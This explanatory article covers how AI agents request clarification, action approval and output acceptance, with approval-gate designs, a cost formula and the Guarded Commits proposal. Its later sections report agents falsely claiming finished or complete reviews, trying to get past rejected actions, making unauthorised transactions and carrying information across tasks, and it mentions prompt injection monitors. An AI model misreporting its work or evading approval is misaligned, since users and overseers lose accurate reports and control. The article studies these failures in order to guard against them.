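# Human approval of AI agents' results: acceptance, follow-up feedback and accountability

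## What an agent asks of its user, and when

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. It is usually built on a large language model, an AI model that writes text in reply to text. A user sets the task, and the agent returns a result, such as a report, a change to a program or a completed booking. During the work, the agent may ask the user for a detail missing from the instruction or for permission to take a step that spends money. Afterwards, it may ask the user to confirm that the result is acceptable. The study of human approval covers these exchanges, how well people check before they approve, and who is accountable if approved work turns out to be wrong.

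An agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs input from a person. Anthropic gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent extracts the amount and vendor from each photo, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may not know the cap, and may stop to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

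A tool is any program or service that the agent can operate. Without tools, the model in this example could read a receipt but not file it. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that some tools bring in information, as when an agent looks up the weather, while others change the outside world, as when it sends an email or buys something. Approval matters most for tools that change the outside world.

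While an agent works, the software records its steps, and the trace is the part of that record the user sees. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) include planned steps, action descriptions, summaries, citations and browser screenshots in the trace. The final output is what the agent delivers when it says the task is done. In the closing report, given at delivery, the agent says what it did and whether it succeeded. The output and report often arrive in one message, but one can be wrong when the other is right. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and 41 per cent said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

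### Four kinds of request

An agent asks a clarifying question to settle something the instruction left open. Bansal and colleagues imagine a user who wants the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers share. The agent can ask which one, or guess from context, for instance by picking the Peter Clark in the user's discipline. Asking takes the user's attention, but guessing risks hours of work on the wrong task. A user who answers commits to a fact or a preference, but not to whatever the agent later does with it.

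An agent requests action approval before it takes a particular step. Bansal and colleagues think an agent should ask when a step uses up resources, can't be undone, or might go against the user's preferences. For other steps the agent should perhaps just go ahead, so as not to bury the user in messages. In one of their examples, an agent tidying a server deletes old files without asking, including project documents that the user had meant to review first. An approval gate is the point at which the software stops the agent until a person, the approver, has answered. Approval covers only the step as the agent described it. It isn't an endorsement of the work that led up to the step, and it doesn't extend to the next one unless the user has chosen a standing permission, which approves steps before the agent proposes them. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval"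 or "block", so that an agent may, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation.

When the work is finished, the agent can request output acceptance, which means asking whether the result serves the user's purpose. A user can say yes even if the result contains mistakes. One participant observed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of six, and thought five was probably good enough. Accepting a result also doesn't mean approving of everything the agent did to produce it. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight and signs the user up for a new credit card because the card makes the ticket cheaper. The user may be happy with the ticket and still object to the card.

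When an agent invites follow-up feedback, it asks the user what it should change. Of the answers an agent can ask for, this one commits the user to the least. In a programming case from Bansal and colleagues, a user complains that a function drops some customers whose names contain special characters. The agent fixes this but breaks the sorting by date. The user had not mentioned the sorting, and it would be a mistake to treat the complaint about names as approval of everything else. Feedback can also be about the next task, as when a traveller says after a holiday that future itineraries should leave more time for rest.

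Coding agents ask for information and decisions more often than for permission, at least when they stop on their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops working. In 35 per cent of cases it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It lacked passwords or access in 12 per cent and sought approval before an action in 11 per cent. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the figures come from one product. They also probably leave out many of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows by default before each action, so the 11 per cent is a poor guide to how often users approve actions.

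### Three suppliers and one purchase order

Suppose the manager of a small mail-order firm asks an agent to compare three suppliers of cardboard boxes, write a recommendation, and send a purchase order for 2,000 boxes to the best supplier.

Before it opens any website, the agent asks whether price or speed of delivery matters more. The manager says price. The agent collects the quotes and finds that supplier A is the cheapest but cannot ship until next month (Bansal and colleagues mention a similar problem for an agent buying business supplies). It asks a second clarifying question, whether next month is too late, and the manager says it is. The agent then writes a two-page recommendation for supplier B and asks whether it is satisfactory, which is a request for output acceptance. Next it fills in the order and asks whether it may send it, which is a request for action approval. Once the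 order has gone, the agent confirms this in its closing report and invites follow-up feedback. The manager asks it to add a column for delivery charges to the comparison.

Suppose the new column shows that supplier C would have been cheaper with delivery included. The agent can correct the recommendation in a minute, but the order is already with supplier B, who may have started to pack it.

Accepting the agent's recommendation also differs from approving the order in what the manager has to check. The manager can judge the recommendation by reading it against the three quotes. To judge the order, which has not been placed yet, the manager has to check the supplier, quantity, price and delivery address on the form. The recommendation may be sound even if the quantity on the order is wrongly entered as 20,000 boxes. The manager may also agree that B is the best supplier but not want to buy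 this month because the firm is short of cash. If an interface shows the recommendation with the order underneath and a single button marked "Looks good", nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager meant to accept the recommendation, approve the order, or both.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably review its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent also said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the remaining developers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but the finding is plausible because an action can do harm that does not show in the code. For example, an agent may read a file of passwords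 and still leave the program exactly as the developer wanted it. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

Irreversible steps, like sending the order, seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic examined nearly a million individual tool calls by agents its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Claude again did the classifying, and it saw each action in isolation. If the estimate is roughly right, the manager's agent will open many pages and read many price lists for every step it cannot undo.

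Both of the manager's answers can go wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, as when the manager accepts a comparison that contains a misread price. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, and liability is its legal form. If 20,000 boxes arrive, the firm will ask who approved the order, and the manager's name is on it. The manager had a trace to consult, but that does not show that anyone could have found the error in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual lists of steps do too little to help people verify the work, and that they create "an illusion of accountability".

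### The approver among five roles

How many of these requests reach the manager depends on how the developers built the agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They name their five levels after the user's role in each, and illustrate them with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. Applied to the boxes, the levels look like this.

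| Level and role | What the user does | In the supplier task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The manager visits the suppliers' sites and has the agent summarise a price list |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work | The manager telephones supplier A while the agent collects the other two quotes |
| 3. Consultant | Supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks what the manager looks for in a supplier, and revises its plan on request |
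| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent settles on supplier B, fills in the order and asks for a yes |
| 5. Observer | Watches a log and can only switch the agent off | The agent sends the order and the manager reads about it |

Consultants and approvers both answer the agent's questions, so the two roles are closer than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues distinguish them by what the question leaves open. Before writing a report, an agent at level 3 may ask the user, as consultant, what the report needs to contain. An agent at level 4 has already picked a format and asks the user, as approver, to confirm it, offering alternatives only if the user refuses. The approver therefore seldom shapes the agent's proposals.

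In this scheme, an "approver" is a user whose only role is to clear obstacles. In the ordinary sense, an approver is anyone who responds at an approval gate or accepts a final output, and users at lower levels do that too. For example, an operator's agent may suggest an action, but it waits for the operator's approval before carrying it out. Observers have no approval gate, but they can still decide afterwards whether the recommendation was good, which is another sign that acceptance and approval are different.

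Feng and colleagues warn that at level 4, users who hear from an agent only occasionally may stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever it proposes, which an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit. They also doubt that moving from level 4 to level 5 always adds much risk. An agent that can earn money on its own after a simple approval from its user poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

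The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The roles may suit designers better than users. When Wu and colleagues piloted a survey question based on them, participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale.

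### Magentic-UI, a system with all four requests

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, such as completing a website's check that its visitor is human. The user can pause the work or take over the browser at any time, and can run several tasks at once.

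When the Orchestrator receives the supplier task, it first judges whether the instruction is clear, and asks a question if it is not. It then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. The manager can edit the steps, ask for a new plan, or press "Accept Plan", and work on the plan starts only after the manager accepts it. A run can take anything from minutes to hours, so Mozannar and colleagues expect a misunderstanding to be much easier to fix at this stage. Users can also use what they know to improve the plan. In the paper's example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer officially sells it.

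In plan review, as in action approval, the manager decides before the agent carries out the steps, but the manager is approving an overall plan. A step such as "send the order to the recommended supplier" includes no supplier or price, because the agent hasn't found them yet. Anthropic offers a similar Plan Mode in Claude Code, partly because users stop paying attention to repeated prompts. The company also says that users tend to want to exercise judgment most on overall strategy, but this is its own impression, and it gives no figures.

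In Magentic-UI, users may still have to approve single actions after they accept a plan. Every action an agent proposes passes through a component called ActionGuard. The developers have marked each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve or disapprove it. Scrolling down a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second language model judges whether to ask the user. An agent submits a purchase order through a web form by clicking a button, so that model's judgment would determine whether the user is asked before the order goes out.

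At the gate, the user can answer yes or no. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the twelve participants wanted to propose an alternative. For example, a manager might want to send the order but change it to 1,500 boxes.

When the task is finished, Magentic-UI shows a final answer and any files it has produced. The manager can check the answer by opening the steps in the trace or by asking questions. The system replies at once unless a question requires new action, as with the missing delivery charges, in which case it starts a new round of planning that takes the earlier task into account. The manager can also have the system save a plan from the finished task and run it again the next time the firm needs boxes. The saved plan includes the steps but not last month's approval of the order, and the new order has to pass through ActionGuard like any other action.

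## How an approval gate works

To send a purchase order, the language model inside an agent writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives the values to use, such as the supplier, quantity and delivery address. Ordinary software, not the model, reads this message and operates the tool. An approval gate sits between the call and the tool.

### From proposal to resumption

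LangChain, a company that makes a framework for building agents, documents each stage of such a gate. Suppose the manager's agent runs on this framework and has just filled in the order for 2,000 boxes from supplier B. The model proposes a call to the tool that submits orders. Before the tool runs, the software looks for the tool's name in a list the developer wrote. For each tool, the developer can choose whether calls run immediately or wait for a person. A tool that isn't on the list runs immediately, so a developer who adds a payment tool has to remember to list it. The developer can also add a condition on the values in the call, for example so that only orders above $250 wait. In LangChain's example, the agent can read data without review but has to wait before it writes a file or runs a database command.

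If the call needs review, the software pauses the run and saves its state, including the waiting call. LangChain tells developers to keep this state in permanent storage when the agent is in production. The manager can then answer the next morning, even if the server has restarted overnight.

The software passes the tool's name and the proposed values to the manager's screen, and the developer can add a description. A description such as "Order boxes from supplier B" is easier to read than a full form, but a manager who sees only that description cannot notice a quantity of 20,000.

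LangChain defines four possible answers:

| Answer | What the software does | In the supplier task |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the call as proposed | The order for 2,000 boxes goes out |
| Edit | Runs the call with changed values | The manager cuts the order to 1,500 boxes |
| Reject | Skips the call and gives the agent the person's feedback | "Not this month, we are short of cash" |
| Respond | Skips the call and gives the agent the person's reply as the tool's result | The agent has asked for the delivery address, and the manager types it |

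"Respond" is for clarifying questions, where the person's reply replaces the tool's result. LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the agent treats the reply as the result of a successful call. If the manager's refusal were sent as a response, the agent's closing report might say that the order had gone out. Other frameworks can work with fewer answers. For example, the ticket-booking agent in CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* waits for the user to approve or reject the booking.

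Whether an edit or rejection works depends on how the agent reacts. LangChain advises reviewers to keep their edits small, since heavy changes to a tool call may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. After a rejection, the agent should drop the action or find an acceptable alternative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes a test of how agents respond to rejection, with a second AI model as the reviewer. In the latest version of the test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 7.3 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

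Once the manager has answered, the software loads the saved state and continues. LangChain reruns the interrupted step from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so if that step emails the supplier before the pause, the supplier gets two emails. Developers should put such actions after the pause. LangChain also checks the condition on the order's value again, and the result has to be the same, or the software may disregard the manager's answer. The result will be the same if the condition depends only on the contents of the call, and not on something that changes, such as the time of day.

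An agent may propose several calls at once, such as orders for boxes and tape. By default, LangChain presents them together and matches answers to calls by their position in a list. In a newer mode, which the company recommends for new agents, each call has its own pause and identifier, so approval for the tape cannot be applied to the boxes. But if a program submits several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while their approval requests still appear open, and answering them again would place the orders twice.

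The manager may also never answer. LangChain can keep a paused run waiting indefinitely, and a developer who wants a deadline has to decide whether an unanswered request counts as refused or approved. Treating it as refused may delay the firm's boxes, while treating it as approved sends the order without anyone having approved it. Supplier B's quote may also be valid only until Friday, so a manager who opens the request on Monday would be approving a price that is no longer on offer. It is better to let the old request expire and have the agent prepare a new one.

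### Where to put the pause, and for which actions

Pausing before execution makes sense for an order, but LangChain also lets developers pause after a step has run, so that a person can review the result before the agent builds on it. For example, the manager can correct a price comparison before the agent bases a recommendation on it. Pausing afterwards doesn't work for sending an email, because the email has already gone out by the time the manager reviews it.

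A developer can also let the agent run and pause it only when there is a sign of danger. OpenAI did this in 2025 for o3 Operator, an agent that used a web browser. A monitor checked the current screenshot and paused the run if it detected suspicious activity. This was meant to catch prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or email to redirect the agent. Such pauses seldom bother the user, but they protect only against threats the monitor can recognise.

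In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI also tested this reviewer on harmful actions by "dots", its always-on agents. The reviewer performed slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Asking the user would settle those cases.

Developers usually sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much harm they can do. When OpenAI released the first Operator in 2025, it listed mistakes that are hard to reverse among the risks, and it had the agent ask for confirmation before critical actions. The o3 version refused the riskiest tasks altogether, asked before it completed a transaction, and required a "Watch Mode" on sensitive sites such as email. For the mail-order firm, such rules might look like this:

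| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Go ahead: open a price list, save a draft | Go ahead, but have someone review the result before anything depends on it: change the reorder levels in the stock system |
| **Hard to undo** | Go ahead up to a spending limit: order a sample box | Ask first: order 2,000 boxes. Refuse: move the firm's savings to a new account |

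An action can move from one cell to another. If supplier B accepts cancellations for an hour, the order becomes hard to undo after that. Small actions also add up, so a spending limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each order. A firm may also want more than one approver for large sums. For example, the manager might approve every order, with a director also approving those above $10,000.

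### When a request is worth making

These categories are a rough substitute for comparing the downsides of asking for approval with the downsides of not asking. The formula below makes this comparison explicit. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real agent.

Let p be the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, and L the loss the firm avoids if someone stops a wrong proposal. If the agent acts without asking for approval, the expected loss is p·L.

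If the agent asks, the interruption costs c. The reviewer catches a wrong proposal with probability d, so wrong proposals still slip through at an expected cost of p·(1 − d)·L. The reviewer may also reject a perfectly good proposal. Let q be the chance of this and F its cost, which adds (1 − p)·q·F. Asking is cheaper than not asking if

p·L > c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·q·F

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives

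**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·q·F**

The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the agent's orders are wrong (p = 0.05), that the manager catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), and that a wrong order costs $400. Each interruption costs $2 of the manager's time. The manager also wrongly rejects one good order in ten (q = 0.1), which costs $5 each time. The expected saving from asking for approval is 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12 per order. The expected cost is $2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $5, or about $2.48, so the agent should ask.

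With L = $40, the left side falls to $1.20 and the right side stays the same, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is a loss of $82.50. Reversibility matters so much in the table above because it lowers L. If the firm can cancel a wrong order, L is only the cost of cancelling it.

If L is again $400 but the manager catches only one wrong order in ten (d = 0.1), perhaps because their attention has fallen after many similar requests, the left side is $2 and the request is no longer worth making. At that detection rate, L would have to exceed $495 to justify the interruption.

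In the last case, letting the agent order without asking is still risky, because the firm expects to lose 0.05 × $400 = $20 per order. Asking an inattentive manager reduces that loss by $2 but costs $2.48. The firm would do better to show the manager something easier to check, or to stop the agent from placing orders of this size.

The formula depends on p, which nobody will know exactly, although in the first case asking remains worthwhile until p drops to about 1 per cent. The formula also uses averages, so a firm that could not survive a particular loss has reason to ask even when going ahead is better on average. Finally, it treats each request separately, but a stream of unnecessary requests may lower d for the one that matters.

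### How often agents ask when they should

LangChain's software stops every call to a tool that the developer has listed for review. This is harder with an agent that operates a computer through the screen, because placing an order and opening the next page are both clicks. Magentic-UI sends clicks that might need approval to a second model. OpenAI instead trains its models to follow a written policy on when to pause and get the user's approval, so whether the user gets a request depends on the model's own judgment.

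OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) scores models on these confirmations during computer use. The three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.98 or 0.99 for high-stakes communication. For "general confirmation" they scored 0.93 or 0.94, no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.94. OpenAI doesn't define the score beside the table or give the number of test cases. If the score is the share of required confirmations that the model requested, 0.98 for financial transactions means that the model failed to ask in 2% of the cases where it should have.

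A model could score well here by asking for confirmation every time. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it also checked for unnecessary confirmation requests, which it had earlier classed as a form of deceptive behaviour.

The newer card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often models produced unwanted outcomes with and without the confirmation policy. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplaces with email, sales software and similar applications, and made the tasks adversarial through ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's rates were much lower without the policy and fell less with it, from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent overall and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for unauthorised transactions.

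A written policy helped the careless model a great deal and the careful one a little. Some unauthorised transactions remained, even though every task could be completed safely. The rates measure only bad outcomes, so they don't show whether a model asked or just acted more cautiously. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

### Why the approval must match what the person saw

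Suppose the manager approves an order for 2,000 boxes at 60 cents each. While the request was waiting, supplier B raised the price to 75 cents, and the agent has updated the form. If the software recorded only that the manager said yes, it can send the new form even though the manager never agreed to 75 cents.

LangChain's "approve" runs the call with its proposed values, including the quantity and the supplier, but conditions outside the call can still change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, treats any early check as provisional because circumstances may change or a reservation may run out before the action takes place. In the paper's design, the software repeats the check just before the action, while a lock prevents other programs from changing the relevant record. If the evidence for the approval is missing or out of date, the software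 abandons the action.

A user may also change the permission while the agent is working. When OpenAI tested whether dots would notice such changes, the dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. They did less well at keeping several tasks separate. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent. Most of these lapses would do little harm, but they are a reason not to rely on the agent to remember what its user approved.

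### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) proposes a system that checks the approval immediately before an irreversible action. The main example is a coding agent that has changed a program. A reviewer looks at the changed lines and the test results, then approves the merge, which makes the change part of the official version. In the past, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login used to carry it out. With an agent, the approver may not hold that login. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version Alice saw or which rules applied.

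In this design, only a small program called the adapter, not the agent, holds the login. The adapter acts only if it finds a valid approval in a ledger, a record that the system can add entries to but cannot otherwise change.

When the process starts, the system freezes the version of the approval rules and the state of the ledger. It then freezes the plan, which lists the steps and marks where a person must decide. When the reviewer answers, it freezes the approved item by storing a hash, a short code computed from the item's content that changes if the content does. It also stores a snapshot of the evidence on the reviewer's screen.

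Just before the action, the adapter makes four checks:

1. The steps that actually ran include the required kind of approval. An approval on a different branch of the plan doesn't count, and the language model has no part in reporting which steps ran.
2. The decision was made under the same version of the rules and the same state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item about to go out has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses only the result.
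4. If the approval reuses an earlier decision, the rules and the relevant context match, the earlier reviewer's credentials are still good enough, and the ledger has a new entry for the reuse. If an automatic rule supplied the approval, the checks attached to that rule have passed.

In the box example, the third check would stop the order at 75 cents because the form no longer matches the approved one. If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the system may ask for a new review.

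The ledger entry includes the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, and the versions of the rules and of the software that displayed the evidence. Someone can later use it to reconstruct what was on the screen, which may matter if the approval becomes evidence in a dispute. They cannot recover what the reviewer learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call with the supplier. A valid entry can also record a wrong decision. If the manager overlooks a wrong delivery address, the adapter will send the boxes there.

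Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their design with existing tools and found none that made all four checks without extra configuration. Permission prompts such as those in Claude Code stop a command before it runs, but they leave no approval record for a final check. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, ties an approval to the changed lines but not to the other evidence the reviewer saw.

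The evaluation shows little more than that the design is feasible. The researchers generated 999 artificial plans, some with a missing or misplaced approval, and the system classified all of them correctly. They also converted 271,035 records of past human decisions from public collections of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. When a record included the finished item, the system reproduced the item's hash. They did not test the design in a live workplace or compare it with an approval process already in use.

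The researchers also examined how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing an earlier decision in a matching case, and how often the person's recorded decision was different. For code, reuse would have skipped only 0.9 per cent of reviews, and the reviewer had decided differently in roughly 4 per cent of those. For writing suggestions, it would have skipped 72 per cent of reviews, but the writer had decided differently in about 38 per cent of those.

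A likely reason is the definition of a match. The proposed change had to be the same for code, but only the preceding text and the prompt template had to match for writing suggestions, so the writer may have been looking at a different suggestion. People probably also disagree more about wording than about code. Still, the result fits the paper's warning that reuse is safe only if the comparison covers everything relevant to the decision.

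An automatic rule for translations did worse. It skipped the review of short passages from low-risk sources if they passed checks on terminology and structure. The recorded human decision had been different in roughly 63 per cent of the additional cases it let through. The reasons are mostly unknown. Using a keyword search, the researchers could label only about 14 per cent of all disagreements in skipped translation reviews, mainly as smoother phrasing or changed word order. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the rule unsafe, although disagreement doesn't prove an error and some of the edits may have been matters of taste. They could trace the extra disagreements to this rule because the ledger recorded which rule was behind each decision.

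## Handing over the result and asking whether it is satisfactory

In the supplier task, the agent delivers the two-page recommendation to the manager with a closing report of a few lines on how it arrived at the recommendation, and asks whether the result is satisfactory.

The closing report matters because few users follow the work as it happens. A developer may give a coding agent a task in the morning and come back to a report in the afternoon. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is then the developer's main account of what the agent changed. Another agent that continues the work may rely on the same report and carry any errors into its own work.

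An agent can attach evidence to its report, such as the three quotes, a booking confirmation or the results of a program's tests. The evidence has to support the claim. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and none fixed. The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

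Good test results can also mislead when they come from too few cases. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from written requirements. The builders could test their work on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished agents on six unseen cases. Where a builder scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples, the finished agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. A customer who saw only the results on the two examples would have had good reason to accept these agents.

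### What each form of the question can tell the agent

Suppose the manager likes the recommendation but hasn't noticed that the prices leave out delivery. The table compares what the agent would learn from five ways of asking. The comparison is based on reasoning about what each answer contains, not on an experiment.

| Form of the question | What a favourable answer tells the agent | What it leaves open |
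|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The manager's overall reaction is positive | Whether the manager liked the choice of supplier, the layout or the speed |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Roughly how pleased the manager is | What would have earned a higher mark |
| "Is this what you wanted?" | The agent understood the request | Whether the facts are right, since a comparison with a misread price is still a comparison |
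| Checklist of the original requirements | Which requirements the manager considers met | Anything the request did not mention, such as delivery charges |
| Silence taken as acceptance | Nothing certain | Whether the manager accepted the result, rejected it or never opened it |

The forms differ even more when the answer is negative. A thumbs down or a 2 out of 5 gives the agent no idea what to change, so it has to ask again or guess. A "no" to "Is this what you wanted?" suggests that the agent misunderstood the request, but not how. With a checklist, the manager can leave "can deliver this month" unticked, so the agent knows what to look at first.

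A checklist takes longer to answer, and its value depends on who fills it in. If the agent ticks every item and asks the manager to confirm, the list only repeats the closing report in another layout. It works better if each item comes with evidence the manager can check, such as the line in supplier B's quote that gives the delivery date.

Not replying takes the user no effort, but silence is very hard to interpret. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They had to leave out cases in which a developer quietly rejected the agent's work or repaired it by hand, because the logs don't show them. Even when developers complained, the conversation showed how the problem ended in only 9.33 per cent of cases. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 44 per cent of the code written by command-line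 agents survived into the final saved versions. A developer who stops replying may well have thrown the result away. An agent may need to close a task after a week without an answer, but it should record "no answer" rather than "accepted".

Designers can also combine forms. In *PersonaCUABench*, a test of agents that operate a web browser, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment on whether the agent did what the user had asked (yes, no or unsure), and a one-sentence reason. The "unsure" option lets users who haven't checked the result say so. The agent can learn from the reason what the rating is about, for instance that the user found a list of dinner options unhelpful.

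None of these questions makes up for information the user lacks. The manager can say whether the recommendation suits the firm, but not whether it accounts for delivery charges without checking. The agent knows, or could find out, that the quotes omit those charges.

### Two closing messages

The agent could hand over its recommendation, before it fills in any order, with this message:

> I've compared all three suppliers, and supplier B is the best choice for your 2,000 boxes. The full recommendation is attached. Are you happy with it?

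The easiest answer for the manager is yes, from which the agent would learn only that the manager has no objection for now. The message also gives the manager no reason to think about delivery charges, so the manager is likely to raise them only after the order has gone out.

A second version could read:

> I recommend supplier B for the 2,000 boxes. B quotes $1,200 and C quotes $1,260. A quotes $1,100 but can't ship until next month, which you said is too late. All three quotes are attached. The prices don't include delivery, so C is cheaper if B charges over $60 more than C for it. I assumed that single-wall boxes are strong enough for your goods. Should I get the delivery charges before you choose?

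A manager who replies only "yes" to this message is telling the agent to find the delivery charges. The manager can also decide that $60 isn't worth the wait and choose B, knowing that the comparison is incomplete. Because the message states the assumption about single-wall boxes, a manager who sells heavy goods can correct it.

The second message roughly follows what Yang and colleagues recommend for coding agents. When an agent says that something is complete or works, they want it to name the version it means, the conditions under which it checked, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin, an add-on for a larger program, using a stand-in for that program. It assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. The agent should have reported that the standalone test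 passed and that it had not yet checked startup in the real program.

An agent can also hedge too much. In another case, an agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but in one it had added only the supporting code. The agent should correct the claim about that one place, because withdrawing the whole claim would avoid a falsehood but hide the work it had done. Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators score overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports differently. They have not tested whether better reports lead users to better decisions.

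The second message is also limited to the assumptions and gaps the agent has identified. If the agent misread B's $1,400 quote as $1,200, it would state the wrong price just as confidently, and the manager would notice only by opening the attached quote.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

An agent might open two of the three quotes and still write that it compared all three. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often agents make such false claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, which were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review the configuration of a computer infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task came with a set of files that could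 all fit into the model's working memory at once, and the researchers had planted defects in the files.

Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Software compared each run's trace with the list of files and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread.

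A language model then classified what the agent had told the user. The prompts had asked agents to report how they scoped their review, so an agent that left out the gap had omitted information it was asked to give.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
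| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two rows misleading. Such reports came from 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, with rates ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within a model family, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews.

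Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Those agents' users at least knew that the review was incomplete, while users who read a false claim of a complete review had no warning that the agent had missed more than half of the defects.

Even in the first row, 17.8 per cent of the runs were superficial, with the agent seeing fewer than half of the lines. An agent can therefore truthfully say "I reviewed every file" while the user learns little about how carefully it looked.

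In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Agents that had to use them were more likely to read every file. But of the reports on reviews that were still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent were misleading, depending on the model. To find out whether an agent read a file, people should check the trace, because asking the agent again may only produce another unreliable report.

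The 67.9 per cent figure does not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### False claims in everyday coding work

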